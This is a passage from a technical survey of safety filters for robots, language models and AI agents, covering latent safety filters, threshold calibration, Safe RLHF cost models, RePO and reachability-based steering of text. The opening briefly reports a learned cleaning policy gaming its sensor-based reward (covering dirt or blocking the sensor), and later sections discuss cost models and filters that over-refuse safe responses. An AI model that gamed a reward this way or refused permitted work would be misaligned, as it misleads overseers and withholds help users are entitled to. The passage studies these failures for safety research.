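The example shows that an ordinary learning program can find such a gap without any hint. It is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, because it used only one layout and one training run per method. The evidence for the repair is weaker still, because half of each batch in the repaired program's 800 episodes of training came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those demonstrations and its deliveries fell back towards zero, so the cost alone was probably not enough.

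Osei could also write a complete cost because the grid allows only two ways to cheat. In a setting with more, a designer might miss one, such as blocking the sensor, and a system that cheated that way would get a cost of zero and a good score. Harm scores for text carry the same risk.

### Failures the sensors cannot reveal

Someone put the rug in the gridworld on purpose, but Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found similar behaviour that nobody had planned. They studied overheating in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (later retitled *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*), because an infrared camera shows it well and a colour camera doesn't.

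In the researchers' simulation, a vehicle can drive onto a round hot plate with a radius of half a metre. The vehicle heats up on the plate and cools down elsewhere, and it fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The colour images show the damage only after the vehicle leaves the plate. The researchers trained two latent safety filters on 4,000 recorded runs, one using only colour images and the other using both colour and infrared images.

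In the next test, a cool vehicle started at rest on the plate. The safety policy with infrared accelerated it off the plate in time, but the one with colour images left it there, and it burned. The colour-image policy had learned to avoid images of failure. In its training data, visible failures occurred only outside the plate, so staying on the plate kept the margin positive.

In a hardware test, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and could only move it up or down. A program labelled a state as failed when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The paper equates this with 77°C, although it gives the camera's range as 57 to 72°C. The ordinary policy held the pan in place, so avoiding failure depended entirely on the filter. Kim and colleagues tested each of three filters 20 times.

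| Images used in training | Images used in operation | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The filter in the last row received only colour images, but during training its world model had to predict the infrared image too. This taught the filter that lifting the pan helps, but not when to lift it. It intervened at widely scattered temperatures, mostly earlier than necessary and perhaps a few times too late. An engineer who checks only whether a filter intervenes would miss this poor timing, and would also miss that the filter in the first row intervened but then left the pan on the heat.

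Kim and colleagues also propose a test to run before anyone builds a filter. It estimates how much of the uncertainty about the failure label an observation removes:

share removed = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label and H(Y|X) is what remains of it once the observation X is known. Colour images removed 18% in the simulation and 22% on the real robot, while colour and infrared together removed 90% and 85%. Classification accuracy gave a less clear warning. Averaged over failed and safe images, it was still 86% and 87% with colour alone.

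The estimate is a lower bound because it depends on how well a simple classifier predicts the label, so a low figure can also mean that the classifier was poor. The hardware figures come from only four held-out runs. The test also requires labels, which came from an infrared camera or a simulator in both experiments. A designer who has no instrument that detects the failure can't run the test.

### Moving the threshold

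The simplest repair is to require more clearance. If a margin is wrong by at most ε, subtracting ε from it ensures that no state from which failure is unavoidable counts as safe. But where the margin was already too strict by ε, it becomes too strict by 2ε. An engineer who subtracts a metre for a bumper that the margin already included cuts the permitted speed at 2 metres from 4.5 to 3.2 m/s unnecessarily. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), a method that computes safety values by random sampling, instead adds up its known sources of numerical error and leaves states in a band around the boundary unclassified.

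Nobody knows ε for a learned margin, so researchers set the threshold from examples. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated their filter three times, counting two images as the same failure if the car's positions were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of each other. The car's closest approach to the forbidden position then averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. They didn't have to retrain the filter, so a user can choose the distance with little extra work.

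How much a stricter threshold restricts a robot depends on what the filter can observe. Kim and colleagues had a robot tilt a bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A colour camera can show a spill once it has happened but gives little warning of one. The researchers used 50 recorded spills to set thresholds that should let through about 12% of spills. The filter with extra sensors could accept any movement with a predicted spill risk below 24%. The filter with colour images had to refuse anything above 2%, because it had predicted a low risk for many movements that ended in a spill.

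With a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with extra sensors allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the colour filter in 18%. Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, but the colour filter was less useful because it had less information.

Mootz and colleagues, in the paper that compared three uses of safety labels, prove a lower limit on how many safe actions a filter must refuse in order to reject every recorded unsafe one. They group recorded actions that look alike to the filter into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action. Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells: 60 in a cell with no unsafe actions, 30 in a cell with one, and 10 in a cell with twenty. The filter must refuse 40 of the 100 safe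 actions, 30 of them because of a single unsafe action. A filter that distinguishes actions within a cell can refuse fewer, so the limit is useful mainly for comparing encoders at the same cell size.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a world model can mispredict a failure missing from its training data. In the paper's example, the training data contained no car entering one of the two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the imagined car jumped to a safe place outside it. A safety value computed from such predictions is far too optimistic.

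Their remedy is to count unfamiliar states as failed. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree, in a way that leaves out randomness in the motion itself. If u is the disagreement, the margin becomes

min{ margin for known failures, κ × (ε − u) },

where ε is the largest disagreement allowed and κ is a positive scaling constant. The recursion then steers the robot away from unfamiliar states as it would from any other failure.

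Seo and colleagues set ε from held-out recordings with conformal prediction, which limits how often the filter treats a familiar movement as unfamiliar. The method can't limit the opposite error, because nobody has a sample of everything missing from the model's training data. To test how much the choice of ε matters, they trained a simulated car only on safe runs, then raised and lowered ε by 0.3.

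| Disagreement allowed | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ε − 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| ε, as calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| ε + 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

Tightening the limit removed 8 percentage points of the safe states with almost no benefit, while loosening it by the same amount eliminated more than half of the protection.

In a harder task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without bringing down the top one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

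| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known and unfamiliar | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, but counting randomness as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Counting unfamiliar states as failures removed a third of the remaining failures, but the filter then controlled the arm more than a third of the time. The method easily becomes too cautious. In the last row, a cruder measure of disagreement prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the runs unfinished.

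Disagreement also fails as a warning when all the networks make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* tests this with a patch of slippery ground that makes a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions still agreed inside the patch, and the car crashed.

The paper's own method compares each prediction with what the cameras record a moment later. It keeps a record of recent errors, draws a region sized to match them around the next prediction, and uses the lowest safety value in that region. The buffer therefore grows and shrinks with the world model's recent errors. In the slippery patch, the errors rose immediately and the car turned away in time.

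The researchers used a real robot arm to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and delayed the camera images by ten frames, about two thirds of a second. Their method rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best competing filter. Each decision took about 40 milliseconds instead of 18. In simulation, more runs went unfinished, partly because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

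The method can react only after an error appears, which is too late if the first error is the accident. It also needs an encoder that registers the danger. In the cart example, a model of the pole alone would predict every reading correctly while the cart rolled off the track.

### Letting people correct the boundary

Some boundaries are wrong because nobody mentioned a constraint in advance. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person tells a moving robot what to avoid, such as an expensive rug. A vision-language model, which links images with words, draws a box around the object in the camera image. The program projects the box onto the floor, adds that area to the failure set, and updates the previous safety value instead of computing a new one from scratch.

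In two simulated homes, only the robot with both the spoken constraint and a safety filter avoided everything it should have. A planner given the same constraint but no filter hit an obstacle in one home and drove over the rug in the other.

The size of the forbidden area depended heavily on the wording. When the person said "floormat and weights", the area was 0.83 times its true size. When they said "exercise station", it was 4.04 times its true size and covered most of the room. The program only adds areas to the failure set, so a clearer second sentence wouldn't shrink the forbidden area.

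Updating the safety value took about 3 seconds, during which the robot could travel 3 metres at its top speed of 1 m/s. The robot avoided the mat when the instruction came 6 or 9 seconds into the run. When the instruction came at 12 seconds, it was too late to avoid the mat, and the robot could only leave the area as quickly as possible.

### Why a buffer is not always enough

A large enough buffer fixes the error from the forgotten bumper, but not the error from using a proxy, because the system can meet a stricter requirement on the proxy with more of the same behaviour. If the cleaning robot had to reach a sensor score of 24 instead of 22, the easiest way to comply would be to cover two more pieces of dirt.

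For an error in the model of motion, a buffer works if the error has a limit. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derived its size for filters that let the safety value fall only gradually. Let α be the fastest rate at which the filter lets the value shrink, as a fraction per second. Let γ be the largest error in the predicted speed of the latent state, and L the steepness of the value. The model error can then lower the value by at most Lγ per second more than planned. At a value of −Lγ/α, the filter demands a rise of Lγ per second, which cancels even the worst error, so the value can't fall any further. The buffer therefore has to be

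Lγ/α.

If the value is a clearance in metres with a steepness of 1, the speed error is at most 0.2 m/s, and the clearance may shrink at up to half its current value per second (α = 0.5), then the buffer is 0.4 metres. Doubling α halves the buffer, but the filter then intervenes later and more abruptly.

Mootz and colleagues show that this buffer covers only the information the encoder keeps. Physical states that share a latent state can differ in how safe they are, and covering the largest such drop in safety requires a second buffer. They estimated both buffers for the cart and pole, using 60 encoders that compressed the state's four quantities into two numbers. Half of the encoders were also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable.

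Model error did not show which encoders were better, averaging 0.96 for the plain ones and 1.29 for those with the extra goal. The second buffer had a median of 0.80 for the plain encoders and 0.03 for the others. Safety in this task has a maximum of 1, at the centre of the track. For all 29 plain encoders that the researchers could assess, the two buffers together left no state that the filter could certify as safe, but they left a usable region for 29 of the 30 others.

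For some encoders, no finite buffer exists. If the controller receives only the pole's readings, the cart's drift doesn't affect them, the drift keeps growing, and safety falls without limit as it grows. Any number computed from the readings is the same for a cart at the centre and for one that left the track long ago. All three conditions are needed to rule out a finite buffer. If the drift died out, or the harm levelled off, a finite buffer would be enough, though it might be very restrictive. If the drift affected the pole even slightly, a program could try to estimate it from the readings.

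In that case, the designer has to know which quantity is missing and change the encoder to keep it. Mootz and colleagues knew the cart's position was missing, and they trained on exact simulated states instead of camera images. Their estimates also come from sampled runs, so designers can use them to rule out a hopeless encoder before anyone relies on it, but not to guarantee that an encoder is good.

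## Scoring harm in the text of language models

As with spilled sweets, people can recognise harmful text, but nobody can write a formula for it. Developers already had a way to train language models on human judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a network called the reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with that network. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a second network that scores harm, and a limit on its score, in *Safe RLHF*. This made the training a constrained problem like those engineers set for robots.

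### Two judgements instead of one

A single preference mixes helpfulness with harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. A labeller choosing the "better" response must privately decide how to weigh the two. Dai and colleagues therefore asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Labellers first marked each response, read together with its prompt, as safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

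A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories:

- hate speech and offensive language;
- discrimination and stereotypes;
- violence and incitement;
- financial crime, property crime and theft;
- violations of privacy;
- drugs, weapons and banned substances;
- unethical behaviour without violence;
- sexual content;
- controversial topics and politics;
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety;
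- terrorism and organised crime;
- self-harm;
- animal abuse;
- child abuse.

This follows the same logic as the minimum of 14 margins, but the cost model trains only on the overall verdict, so a divisive political opinion and instructions for an attack can carry the same label, "unsafe".

The labels came from a sister project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which reported that labellers agreed on 82% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts but on only 61% of judgements about which of two responses was more harmless. In a smaller comparison by Dai and colleagues, labellers agreed 67% of the time on harmlessness and 69% on helpfulness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

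### The loss, term by term

The *cost model* gives each response a score C, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones, so −C plays the part of a margin. Take a pair in which people judged response 1 more harmful than response 2. The training loss for that pair is

loss = −ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂),

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

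The first term is small when response 1 scores well above response 2. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the odds that one item beats another. The other two terms are small when the sign of each score matches its label.

Suppose response 1 is harmful and scores 2, and response 2 is harmless and scores −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, a total of 0.49. If both scores rise by 2, the first term stays at 0.05 because the difference is still 3. But the harmless response now scores +1, so its term rises to 1.31 and the total to 1.38. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish the two sets of scores, so only the yes-or-no labels fix zero as the line between harmless and harmful.

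The sign of the score matched the label for 96% of test responses in the first round of training, and for 85% and 86% in the next two. The model ordered about three quarters of the pairs correctly in each round. Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, but this reduced harm much less.

### From every response to the average

The original aim was to maximise the reward while keeping C at or below zero for every response to every prompt. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

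E[C] ≤ −d.

They set −d to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the second and third, and enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that still drew harmful answers.

The share of responses that people judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. People also rated the final model above the original by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance than the multiplier. The study used only single-turn conversations, so it doesn't cover harm that builds up over several exchanges.

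### What an average hides

Suppose a model gives two responses, with costs of −9 and +3. Their average is −3, which meets even the stricter limit, although the second response is harmful.

The trouble comes partly from what the scores mean. The yes-or-no terms train σ(C) to approximate the probability that people would call a response harmful. This reading is rough because the comparisons also affect the score, but it gives almost 0% for the first response and 95% for the second, an average of 48%. Averaging the scores before converting them to a probability gives 5%, because the first response's extreme score outweighs the second's.

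Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". To prevent it, they count only the positive part of each cost, max{0, C}. The two responses then count as 0 and 3, and their average of 1.5 exceeds a limit of zero. Since none of these numbers can be negative, their average is zero only if every response has a cost of zero or less, which is what Dai and colleagues originally wanted.

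Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) splits each batch of responses by the sign of their cost, which is positive for harmful responses. Harmless responses train the model for reward alone, and harmful ones train it for reward minus a weighted cost. The weight grows by an amount proportional to the batch's average cost, with negative costs counted as zero. It is capped and never falls.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost at or below zero | Safe according to GPT-4 |
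|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | instructions only | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

The fifth row shows compensation in a trained model. Its average cost is far below zero, but 23% of its responses have costs above zero. RePO removed more than half of the remaining harmful responses from both models without making them less helpful than they were at the start. The fourth column makes all the trained models look better than they are, because the cost model that graded them also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the values in the last two columns can't be compared, but the methods rank in the same order in both.

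RePO does not penalize a response whose cost is below zero, even if the cost is −0.1 and the cost model is slightly wrong. As with costs that stop at the edge of a hazard, a designer could start the penalty earlier, at −3 for example, and accept more refusals.

### Limits that hold with high confidence

A model can also meet its limit in training by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a test on prompts that they hold back from training. If the m held-out responses have a mean cost c̄ and a standard deviation s, the test calculates

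upper bound = c̄ + t × s/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence. The method releases the model only if this bound is at or below zero, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. During training it uses a deliberately pessimistic limit, so that the model is likely to pass.

The guarantee covers the mean cost, not individual responses. A model might have costs of −9 on half of 4,000 held-out prompts and +3 on the other half. The mean is −3 and the standard deviation is 6, so at 90% confidence the upper bound is −3 + 1.28 × 6/√4000, or about −2.88. The model passes easily even though half of its responses are harmful, because the negative costs offset the positive ones. Applying the same test to the positive parts of the costs, with a small positive tolerance, would reject this model.

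Zero also means less here, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone. Adding any constant to all its scores, or a different constant for each prompt, wouldn't change the loss. The position of zero therefore depends on details of the training, and a guarantee that the mean score is below zero doesn't correspond to any judgement a person made.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never released a model whose mean cost was above the limit. Thirty successes are barely enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. In a second experiment with one trial per setting, the researchers tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits, −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. All these results assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as in training, which people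 looking for weaknesses will not do.

### Do cost models react to wording?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model responds to alarming words more than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scores this response at 0.80, on the harmful side. It gives 0.70 to a response that calls social engineering dangerous and unethical and tells the user not to attempt it.

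In a larger test, they generated responses to 1,000 prompts with Safe RLHF and scored them with both cost models. Safe RLHF's cost model classified 94 responses as safe, and people agreed on 86 of them. The new cost model classified 786 as safe, and people agreed on 714. People agreed with about 91% of each model's safe classifications, but Safe RLHF's model rejected at least 628 responses that people considered safe.

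These figures show that the old model was far too strict in this test, but keywords may not be the reason. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, the old model also accepted very few refusals of harmful requests (14, against 187 for the new model). A misplaced zero could explain why a network rejects nearly everything. Peng and colleagues had found that 91% of Safe RLHF's responses to other prompts scored below zero, whereas Pandit and colleagues found 9%. Differences in prompts, scale or threshold may account for some of that gap. Replacing the alarming words in a response with neutral ones and measuring how far the score moves would test the keyword claim directly.

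Pandit and colleagues' second criticism is that the comparisons outweigh the labels and can push a harmless response above zero, because five responses to a prompt have only five labels but form ten pairs. They count each label once, but in the loss that Dai and colleagues print, every pair includes the labels of both its responses, so the ten pairs contribute twenty label terms. If the highest-scoring harmless response has a score of zero or more, its label pushes the score down in each pair with a strength of at least one half. A comparison with another harmless response can push the score up with a strength of at most one half, and a comparison with a harmful one pushes it down, since Ji and colleagues' rules always rank harmful responses as worse. The score therefore settles below zero if the network can set each score freely. A real network can't, so it may still make mistakes, but they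 don't follow from the number of pairs.

As a remedy, Pandit and colleagues dropped the comparisons and trained a classifier on 2,500 labelled responses, including harmless ones that contain sensitive terms. They used its output, between 0 and 1, as the cost. Their model differed from the one they tested it against in its data, loss and underlying network, so the improvement could come mainly from the better-chosen examples. Dai and colleagues got a poor result using a classifier's output, which also suggests that the change of loss isn't enough to explain the improvement.

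The new training objective subtracts

λ × max{0, average cost − limit}

from the average reward, with a fixed λ. RePO takes the positive part before averaging and this method takes it afterwards, so a harmful response can still hide among harmless ones. Compensation is weaker than in Safe RLHF, though, because no cost can fall below 0. With a limit of 0.1, for example, one response at 0.95 would need about ten at 0.01 to offset it. Pandit and colleagues chose the average deliberately, since they expected a limit on every response to make training brittle.

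People compared the new model's responses with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts and judged the new model's less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times. The combined method seems to be an improvement, though it addresses the complaint about excessive strictness better than the complaint about keywords. "Certifiable" refers only to the average of a learned score.

### Applying the limit while the model writes

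Later researchers have modified Safe RLHF. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, list SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. It generates several responses to each prompt and picks the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. A search on a small set of prompts finds the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit.

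In these tests on models with about 3 billion parameters, LARA gave the best balance among the methods that don't retrain the model, but Safe RLHF, by then nearly three years old, gave the best balance overall. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, barely distinguished between LARA's settings of λ. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate reward and cost models. Language models' judgements, including some of those above, may therefore partly reflect a response's general quality.

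The same tests included methods that steer each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at one step. These methods have to score unfinished responses. One used a reward model trained on complete responses, and another applied the label of each complete response to all of its beginnings. Both did poorly. A third method, CD-Q, did better by training a network to predict the eventual score from an unfinished response. This network is a value function, which, like a safety value, estimates future outcomes.

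### Reachability over tokens

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply reachability analysis to this problem. Each token is a step, and the state is the list of numbers that represents the latest token in one of the network's inner layers. Their margin is

margin = 0.5 − probability that the text so far is offensive,

where the probability comes from a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A small network learns the lowest margin that the rest of the response will reach, using the usual discounted recursion.

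This value differs from the safety value only in assuming that the language model always picks its most likely next token and that nobody intervenes. A negative value therefore means that the response is heading for offensive text, not that offensive text is unavoidable. When the value falls to a threshold, a filter tries small random changes to the model's internal state and keeps the change that gives the highest value.

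On Llama 2 7B, the monitor flagged 98% of the responses that ended up offensive and 25% of those that didn't. About 14% of this model's responses to one set of test prompts were offensive. If the same error rates hold there, 1,000 responses would produce about 139 correct warnings and 215 false alarms. A simpler version, trained only on how each response ended, flagged 96% of the offensive responses and 16% of the others. The first monitor's use of the minimum margin over a response may explain some of the difference, because a response that quotes an insult and then condemns it can have a negative margin halfway through, but the test scored only the finished text.

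On average, the warnings came 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text. The next table covers prompts that led to offensive responses without steering. "Earlier method" is the better of two older methods, and coherence is the similarity between the internal representations of the prompt and the response.

| Model | Made inoffensive, earlier method | Made inoffensive, reachability | Coherence, earlier method | Coherence, reachability |
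|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 33% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 73% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 69% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Falcon 7B | 30% | 54% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The tweet classifier supplied both the margin and the final verdicts, so the results show that the filter can lower that classifier's score but are weaker evidence that it reduces harm. One set of test prompts contained 3,000 harmful instructions designed to defeat a model's safeguards, yet the classifier labeled between 96% and 99.6% of the unsteered responses safe. Some of these models have had little or no training in refusing requests, so a more likely explanation than refusal is that the classifier labels dangerous responses safe when they are politely worded. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their experiments cover only offensive language, and that other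 kinds of harm would need other classifiers.

### Keeping a clearance

Other researchers filter text gradually with control barrier functions, but these can let it come arbitrarily close to the boundary. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum clearance ε and a higher target clearance. They define a penalty,

V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε)),

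which grows without limit as the margin h falls towards ε. The filter then requires V to move towards its value at the target.

In the simulation, ε is 0.1 and the target is 0.3. At a margin of 0.2, the rule requires the margin to rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time. At 0.5, it may fall by as much as 0.73. The filter satisfies the rule by adjusting the first token's representation, which influences the last token through the network's attention.

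The proof treats the network's layers as continuous time and allows corrections of any size. It holds only in a region where the first token can still affect the classifier's score, and it doesn't cover the networks that companies deploy. The simulation had two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34 with the new filter, compared with 0.08 with an ordinary barrier filter. No trial crossed the boundary with either filter, but 1.3% of trials with the new one came closer than the minimum clearance allowed. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the program adjusts the token in separate steps, whereas the proof assumes continuous adjustment.

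### What "distance to harm" means

In that simulation, distance has a clear meaning because the researchers chose a safe direction on the circle. The last token's margin is the cosine of its angle from that direction, minus 0.5. The boundary lies at 60 degrees, the minimum clearance at about 53 and the target at about 37. Nobody knows of such a direction for general harm in a real language model, so a classifier's score must replace it. A clearance of 0.1 then means 0.1 on the classifier's scale. If a smooth approximation of the classifier is wrong by up to 0.04, only 0.06 of that clearance is certain. Neither figure accounts for harm that the original classifier misses.

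The distance between a model's internal states depends on arbitrary features of the network. An engineer could multiply all the numbers in a layer by ten and divide the weights applied to them by ten. The model would write the same text, but every distance in that layer would be ten times as large. Karnik and Bansal's filter limits its corrections by a distance of this kind, so the limit has to be set separately for each model and layer.

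The number of tokens before harm has a natural unit, and an engineer can use it to work out how much time a filter has to act. It doesn't measure how bad the harm will be, and a long polite introduction increases it without making the response any safer. Distance in wording is no better as a measure, because removing "never" from "Never heat this in a sealed container" turns it into dangerous advice.

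Safe RLHF's comparisons come closest to measuring severity, because labellers judged which response was worse. But they agreed little more often than chance, and they compared only responses to the same prompt, never an insult in one conversation with a wrong drug dose in another. The average cost still adds those two scores, much as a robot's margin might add metres to radians. To put such harms on one scale, labellers would have to compare them across prompts, which would require considering what happens after someone acts on the text.

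## Encoding the consequences of what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts for a user by clicking, buying or steering. It can do harm with words that no text classifier would flag. For example, "Proceed to checkout" is harmless when the cart holds $40 of groceries but harmful when it holds $4,000 of electronics the user can't afford. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose to define failure by the resulting state of the world and the user, regardless of the words that led to it.

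### Failure as a state of the world and the person

The failure set contains every state that violates one of a person's critical needs, for example because the person is injured, financially ruined, socially ostracised or psychologically harmed. A state includes the person's mental state, which no program can read directly. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may not detect its effect on the user. The filter therefore uses an *inferred failure set*, which contains the system's internal states in which it infers that the person may have been harmed.

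Bajcsy and Fisac treat the interaction as a game, as Mitchell and colleagues did for two aircraft. The AI system acts to keep the margin high, while an imagined adversary picks the human responses that lower it most. The adversary can pick only from a set of responses that the designer considers possible. Enlarging this set makes the filter more cautious, but a small set leaves out the responses of unusual users, so the filter doesn't guard against them.

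Such a filter provably keeps the system out of the inferred failure set if the starting state passes the filter's check, the person stays within the assumed set of responses, and the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy can stay safe. The proof doesn't cover harms that the system fails to infer, so the theorem still holds when the chatbot doesn't detect that the user is hurt. The vehicle that stayed on a hot plate because its colour camera couldn't show the damage had the same problem.

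Someone also has to say what belongs in the failure set. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources:

- rules that designers write for everybody;
- common sense, such as the need not to be electrocuted, which a large model may have picked up from its training text;
- direct statements from a user, for example about a severe allergy;
- inference from behaviour, such as signs that a topic distresses a particular user.

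Bajcsy and Fisac's evidence for common sense is an anecdote. They showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot tells a user, whose parents are out, to microwave popcorn in a covered bowl. GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the cover. A system that infers from behaviour what distresses someone could also use that knowledge against them, and Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could use their methods to manipulate people.

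### Driving, shopping and giving advice

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a filter of this kind, called ReGuard, in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Most existing guardrails for language models classify an output and block it if it looks harmful, but refusing to steer doesn't help a car already heading for an obstacle. ReGuard supplies a replacement action as well as a warning.

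A small language model with a billion parameters learns to predict the lowest future margin for each possible action, using the usual discounted recursion. During training, a simulator computes the margin from the true state. In use, the model receives only a text description.

In the first test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two round obstacles towards a finish line. Every half second, the model reads a description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses left, right or straight on. The failure margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and a target margin covers the finish line.

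| Who steers | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, marked by that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, marked by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

One-step training rewards each action according to a judge's prediction of whether it will keep the car safe. With a perfect judge, it did slightly better than ReGuard, but with a realistic one it failed more often than it succeeded. ReGuard therefore has the advantage when no perfect judge is available, because it learns from simulated outcomes. The GPT models are weak baselines because they had no training on the task and stronger models have since replaced them.

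ReGuard's warnings were less reliable than its steering. It correctly classified as safe 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could still recover, but it flagged only 56% of those from which the fallback would fail, leaving 44% as false safes. Pandya and colleagues explain that the model overestimates how well its fallback can recover. Discounting also pushes errors towards false safes, though its effect should be modest with a discount factor of 0.99 and a course of about 20 steps.

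The researchers also used ReGuard as a switching filter while other language models drove, and the same trained filter raised the success rate of every model they tried. They compared it with a monitor that stops the car when it predicts that the next action will cause a crash. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, and no more cars reached the goal than without a filter. Giving the monitor a good recovery policy barely helped. It had learned to recognise the failure set rather than the unsafe set, so its warnings came too late to act on.

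The second test used a shopping website. The cart holds up to ten items, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. The margin is

budget − cart total.

A cart worth $68.50 has a margin of −18.50. Under the usual minimum over time, this cart would count as failed whatever the agent removed. A designer who wants to allow corrections therefore has to apply the margin only at checkout, which is how Pandya and colleagues measured success. After 150 hours of training on one graphics card, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and ReGuard's base model succeeded with five without that training. A few lines of ordinary code would have done as well as ReGuard or GPT-4o, because removing the five most expensive items always gives the lowest possible total.

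In the third test, the model could only advise a driver simulated by another language model. The adviser's instructions included the correct steering choice, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver. One simulated driver was cooperative, and the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent.

| Driver | Adviser | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | none | 44.9% | 54.7% |
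| Cooperative | ReGuard, when it saw danger | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Needs urgency | none | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Needs urgency | ReGuard, when it saw danger | 41.6% | 57.1% |

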